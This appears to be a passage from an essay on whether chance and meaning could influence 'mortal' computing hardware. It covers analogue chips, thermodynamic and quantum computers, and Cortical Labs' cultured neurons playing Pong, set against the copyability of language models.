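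By this definition, language models are immortal, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run them elsewhere. This is true even if a particular conversation can't be repeated, and ordinary physical events such as a day's weather can't be repeated either. Mortality also doesn't require chance. A chip with fixed flaws, like the mechanism with worn gears, could be deterministic and still be practically impossible to copy.

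In analogue chips, however, physical noise affects the results. At room temperature, heat makes the voltage on a very small capacitor (one femtofarad) fluctuate by about 2 millivolts. This would not change the output of the logic gate described earlier, because 0.898 volts reads as a 1 just as 0.900 does. An analogue chip includes the fluctuation in its sum, which could make a robot turn the other way if its two options were almost evenly balanced.

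Thermal noise may well be indeterministic. The physicists Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips estimated in 2014 that quantum uncertainty makes the motion of molecules in water unpredictable after about one collision, and that of billiard balls after about eight. If standard quantum mechanics is right, much of what engineers call thermal noise was still undetermined shortly before it occurred. On Bohm's theory, it was determined but unknown. Either way, the size of the fluctuations depends on the temperature and the component, and is unrelated to what the machine needs.

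*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) argues that if consciousness is a computation at all, it must be a mortal one, not a program that any suitable computer could run. This would tie a mind to particular hardware, but wouldn't require that hardware to have an open future. A mortal chip also comes closer than a language model to having something irrevocable to lose, but unlike a bacterium, it doesn't repair or maintain itself.

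### Thermodynamic and quantum computers

Thermodynamic computers use heat as a source of random numbers. Companies such as Extropic and Normal Computing have built prototypes. A basic component in some designs is a circuit that flickers between 0 and 1, and gives 1 with a probability of

1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where x depends on a voltage that the engineer sets. For two candidate words, this is the same as the language model's formula at a temperature setting of 1, with x as the difference between their scores. If x is 1, the circuit gives a 1 about 73 per cent of the time. A language model could therefore use such a circuit to choose between "left" and "right", and its choice would depend on thermal noise at that moment instead of on a seed.

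Chance then affects behaviour directly, because the machine is built to produce random samples. But its designers set the odds, so the robot would only have replaced a seeded choice that had a 73 per cent chance of "left" with a physically random one that had the same chance.

These machines are also well suited to running the self-optimising networks that Froese uses to model irruption. In the network of four units, the best arrangements had an energy of −7 and the mediocre ones −5. In a physical version of the network, heat moves the units from one arrangement to another, so no program has to reset them. At a temperature of 1, in the same units as the energy, the network spends e² ≈ 7.4 times as long in each of the best arrangements as in each of the mediocre ones. The energies and the temperature fully explain this difference, so it is no evidence that anything matters to the network.

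Quantum computers are the clearest candidates for machines in which chance operates as they run, since on the standard view each measurement at the end of a calculation has an open result. Programmers usually try to limit the effect of this chance. Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers sometimes produces a useless measurement, and the user then runs it again. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, so chance affects how long the search takes but not which answer the user accepts. In 2019 a team at Google used a quantum processor for a task that required random outputs, and judged its performance partly by how well the frequencies of those outputs matched the predictions of quantum theory. If meaning had influenced those frequencies, the processor would have matched the predictions less well and been judged to perform worse.

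### Living neurons

Some machines contain living cells. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses signalled the ball's position to the cells, and the difference in activity between regions of the culture moved the paddle. The cells received a brief, regular stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of irregular stimulation when it missed. The cultures' rallies became longer over a 20-minute session, with signs of improvement within five minutes, but cultures that received no feedback did not improve. Cortical Labs now sells a computer of this kind, with a life-support system for the cells.

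Neurons have plenty of noise that might be live chance. Heat makes the channels in their membranes flicker open and shut, and a synapse often fails to release its chemical signal when an impulse arrives. Such events may determine whether a neuron close to its threshold fires, so they could easily affect where the paddle goes. No engineer has verified the cells against a specification, so Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem doesn't apply to them, though it still applies to the chips that run the game.

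The cells also have the best claim to meaning of any system considered here. They maintain themselves and can die, so on the enactive view some things may be good or bad for them. But hitting or missing the ball isn't obviously good or bad for them, because the technicians supply nutrients either way. Kagan and colleagues explained the improvement with a theory that neurons act to make their input more predictable. They called the cultures sentient, meaning only that they respond adaptively to what they sense. Other neuroscientists published objections to the word in the same journal.

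If Froese and Taguchi are right that physics is incomplete in living bodies, it should also be incomplete in these cultures, which an experimenter can record far more thoroughly than a human brain. She could make the supply of nutrients depend on the game, so that the ball mattered to the cells' survival, and look for changes in their firing that no physical measurement explained. But a shortage of nutrients would also change the cells' chemistry, so she would face the same obstacle as in the two-slit test.
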